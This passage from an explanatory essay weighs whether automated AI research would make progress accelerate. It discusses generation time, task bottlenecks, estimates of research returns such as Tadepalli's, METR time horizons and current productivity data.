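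Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each feedback loop would sustain acceleration on its own at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements, but their order makes sense because building a second chip factory requires far fewer new ideas than finding a better algorithm.

Feedback loops that run through economic output are slower than those that run through software, because a chip factory takes years to build while a software improvement can spread in days. Money and politics may slow the loops through output further. Cunningham and colleagues say AI companies might "run out of GDP", meaning the economy would not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments. They also report that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects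 in the first three months of 2026.

### The time around the loop

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can contribute to research. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time, and argues that earlier models neglected it.

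In a continuous model, growth accelerates forever without reaching a singularity only in a narrow range of cases between exponential and hyperbolic growth. When each round takes time, this kind of growth becomes the normal result.

To see why, suppose every round takes a year. Only ten rounds fit into ten years, and each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total is finite. The same is true if rounds become shorter but never shorter than some minimum, such as a week.

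Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the lengths of successive rounds. Ord proves that a singularity occurs only if two conditions hold:

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time;
- the level rises without limit as the rounds continue.

He illustrates the theorem with two extreme cases, which show that shortening the rounds matters more than making each one more productive. In the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, and each multiplies the level A by 2^A. The level grows extremely fast, but the sum of the times has no limit, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to the level. These rounds take about 100 years in total, and the level reaches infinity at the end of that time.

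In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed halves the time needed for the next. This is the B = 1 pattern again, so if the first doubling took two years, computing speed would become infinite after four years.

Ord doubts that real rounds can shrink like this. Some may take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the instructions that organise its own work, but he expects the gains from such changes to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit once research is very fast.

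In a model that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. All growth beyond the thousandfold gain therefore has to happen in about three days. If each round of improvement includes a training run of several weeks, that is too short for even one more round.

A minimum generation time would not prevent very fast growth. Suppose that the first round takes 12 months, each later round is 10% shorter, and every round doubles the level. If rounds could keep getting shorter without limit, the singularity would come after ten years. If rounds cannot be shorter than three months, they reach that minimum after nearly eight years. Growth then stops accelerating and becomes exponential, with the level doubling every three months, or rising sixteenfold a year. Ord thinks a sequence like this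 is plausible, with growth levelling off later as AI approaches some limit on its ability. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up with no acceleration would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Human generations

People also have a generation time, which is about 30 years for population growth, and no invention has shortened it. By Kremer's figures, the population took more than 5,000 generations to double when *Homo sapiens* appeared. It took about 41 generations around 1 CE, about five after 1750, and slightly more than one in the 1960s.

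For almost all of human history, the generation time was too short to matter, so a continuous equation was a good approximation. Ord's objection to singularities therefore does not weaken the hyperbolic account of the delay.

Population growth would probably have stopped accelerating soon even if parents had not chosen smaller families. The growth rate peaked at about 2% a year. If every couple raised four children to adulthood, the population would double each generation, which is growth of 2.3% a year. Six children would give 3.7%, so the rate could hardly have doubled again.

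AI development starts with a much shorter generation time than human reproduction does. If developers need six months to produce a new system, they can complete 60 rounds in one 30-year human generation. The acceleration could therefore go much further before generation time stopped it.

### Tasks that stay slow

The main argument against an AI-driven acceleration is that some tasks may remain slow and limit overall output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed a model in which output requires many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. As the automated tasks become cheap, the remaining ones make up a growing share of total cost and eventually determine how fast output can grow. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. In 2026 Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used a similar model to argue that such "weak links" moderate explosive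 growth.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the model of Aghion and his co-authors to AI research. Suppose that AI does 90% of the tasks in a research project instantly and for free, and people still have to do the other 10%. If the project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, the human researchers do best by moving to the remaining tasks. Ten times as many people then work on each of those, so research becomes ten times as fast, and making AI faster cannot speed it up further.

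The limit is higher if extra work on one task can partly make up for too little work on another, as when researchers run many cheap experiments because they lack someone with the judgement to choose the best one. Write m for the share of tasks that only people can do, and ε for how easily tasks substitute for one another, with zero meaning not at all. Tadepalli's formula for the greatest possible speed-up is then

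m^(−1/(1−ε))

The table compares fixed proportions with an ε of 0.61, his central assumption.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Greatest speed-up, ε = 0 | Greatest speed-up, ε = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

The human loop never had a limit like this. Kremer's equation for output includes fixed land, which slows growth but doesn't cap it, because enough people and ideas can make up for any shortage of land. More importantly, each additional person could do every kind of work that people do, whereas additional AI systems can do only the tasks that AI has mastered. The history of population growth is therefore a good guide to AI only if AI can do nearly everything.

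Supporters of the acceleration reply that the limit keeps rising as AI masters more tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli calculates that this requires the greatest possible speed-up to double each time total research doubles. With an ε of 0.61, the share of tasks left to people must fall by at least 24% with each doubling of research, and with fixed proportions it must halve.

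Tadepalli estimates the actual rate from the time horizon measured by the nonprofit METR, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that an AI system completes half of the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of this growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work each doubling of the time horizon automates. On his central figures, a doubling of research cuts the share left to people by about 60%, which is more than enough even with fixed proportions.

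This is a reasonable answer to the claim that bottlenecks must stop the loop, but the measurement behind it is weak. METR's tasks are software and research problems with checkable results, and Tadepalli has to assume that a system that can do long tasks can also do all shorter ones. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability only on the kinds of task in the test. A system could achieve that and still be poor at choosing which question to study, for instance.

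The need to run experiments could also slow research, and Tadepalli's model leaves it out. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A million artificial researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

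Even successful automation may produce only a spurt of growth. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one almost free, the total cost falls by almost half, and then progress stops until AI can improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues think spurts like this are likely, because AI is better at improving things that are easy to test.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) concludes that AI's effect on a field of research depends on what share of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A field such as cancer treatment, where trials take years, could therefore speed up much less than software design.

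### Estimates of research returns

Several researchers have estimated the ratio λ/(1−φ) for AI software by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Tadepalli compares his estimate with earlier ones by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last column converts each central estimate into B, assuming λ = 1.

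| Estimate | Kind of software | Ratio | Range | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.47 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.17 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.07 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | −0.20 |
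| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 | – |

Four of the six ranges extend below 1, so the data do not show whether software could accelerate without more compute. But the lowest value in the table, 0.4, is still above the human loop's threshold of one third.

A ratio barely above 1 would also produce a very mild acceleration. With a B of 0.07, each doubling of efficiency takes about 95% as long as the one before. After ten doublings, which multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, the next doubling would still take more than 60% as long as the first. With a B of 1, it would take a thousandth as long.

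Tadepalli's estimate uses growth of about 2.5-fold a year in efficiency and about 2.4-fold a year in research staff. The efficiency figure pools four estimates, the most relevant of which tracks the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. He drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the uncertain quantities. Software was efficient enough to sustain the acceleration in 56% of them, automation was fast enough in 85%, and both were true in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

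The estimate may be too high because it attributes all progress to staff growth, even though the staff also had more and more computers for experiments. If total research effort grew as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, about 3.3-fold a year, the ratio would fall to roughly 0.77.

Past software improvements may have depended on growing compute in another way. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. Many of the gains appeared mainly in large training runs. If that remains true, better algorithms will bring much less progress in the situation the software model describes, where compute stops growing.

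Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. They calculate that each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration. For comparison, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

They then estimate how much AI has actually raised productivity. Early in 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to overestimate such gains and engineering is only part of research.

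But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the effect would be 19% per point, above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough but seem to be getting stronger. Their conclusion is fair, although the comparison relies heavily on engineers' opinions of their own productivity.

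The industry may also reach the threshold more easily than any one company could. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that organisations that share improvements can sustain acceleration together even if none could alone. Human groups in contact with one another had the same advantage over isolated groups.

### Output so far

National statistics show no sign of a new acceleration yet. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is ordinary growth. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their companies over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

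These figures are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence about what comes next, because the early part of an acceleration is hard to see. An economy growing at 3% a year with a B of 0.5 would grow at only about 3.5% ten years later, a change that a recession or a good year could easily hide. A loop as strong as the one in Davidson and colleagues' simulation would show up much sooner, but the simulation starts from fully automated software research, which companies have not reached.

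Software companies use AI more than most, so they should feel its effects early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study, described by MIT Sloan, that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck could produce this gap. Suppose each release takes a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build and testing it, and AI speeds up only the coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and releases rise by 30%, coding must originally have taken about 36% of the time. Instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is rough because it uses the largest effect in the study, a 180% increase, rather than the average. It also assumes that AI never learns to do the other work, but supporters of the acceleration expect the share of work left to people to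 shrink.

AI research could also accelerate without a visible effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving an algorithm against a clear test, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. The software loop needs only narrow abilities, so its first signs would appear inside AI companies, in figures they rarely publish. Ord suggests requiring the companies to report how long each new generation of models takes to produce, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much of their research spending goes to people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.
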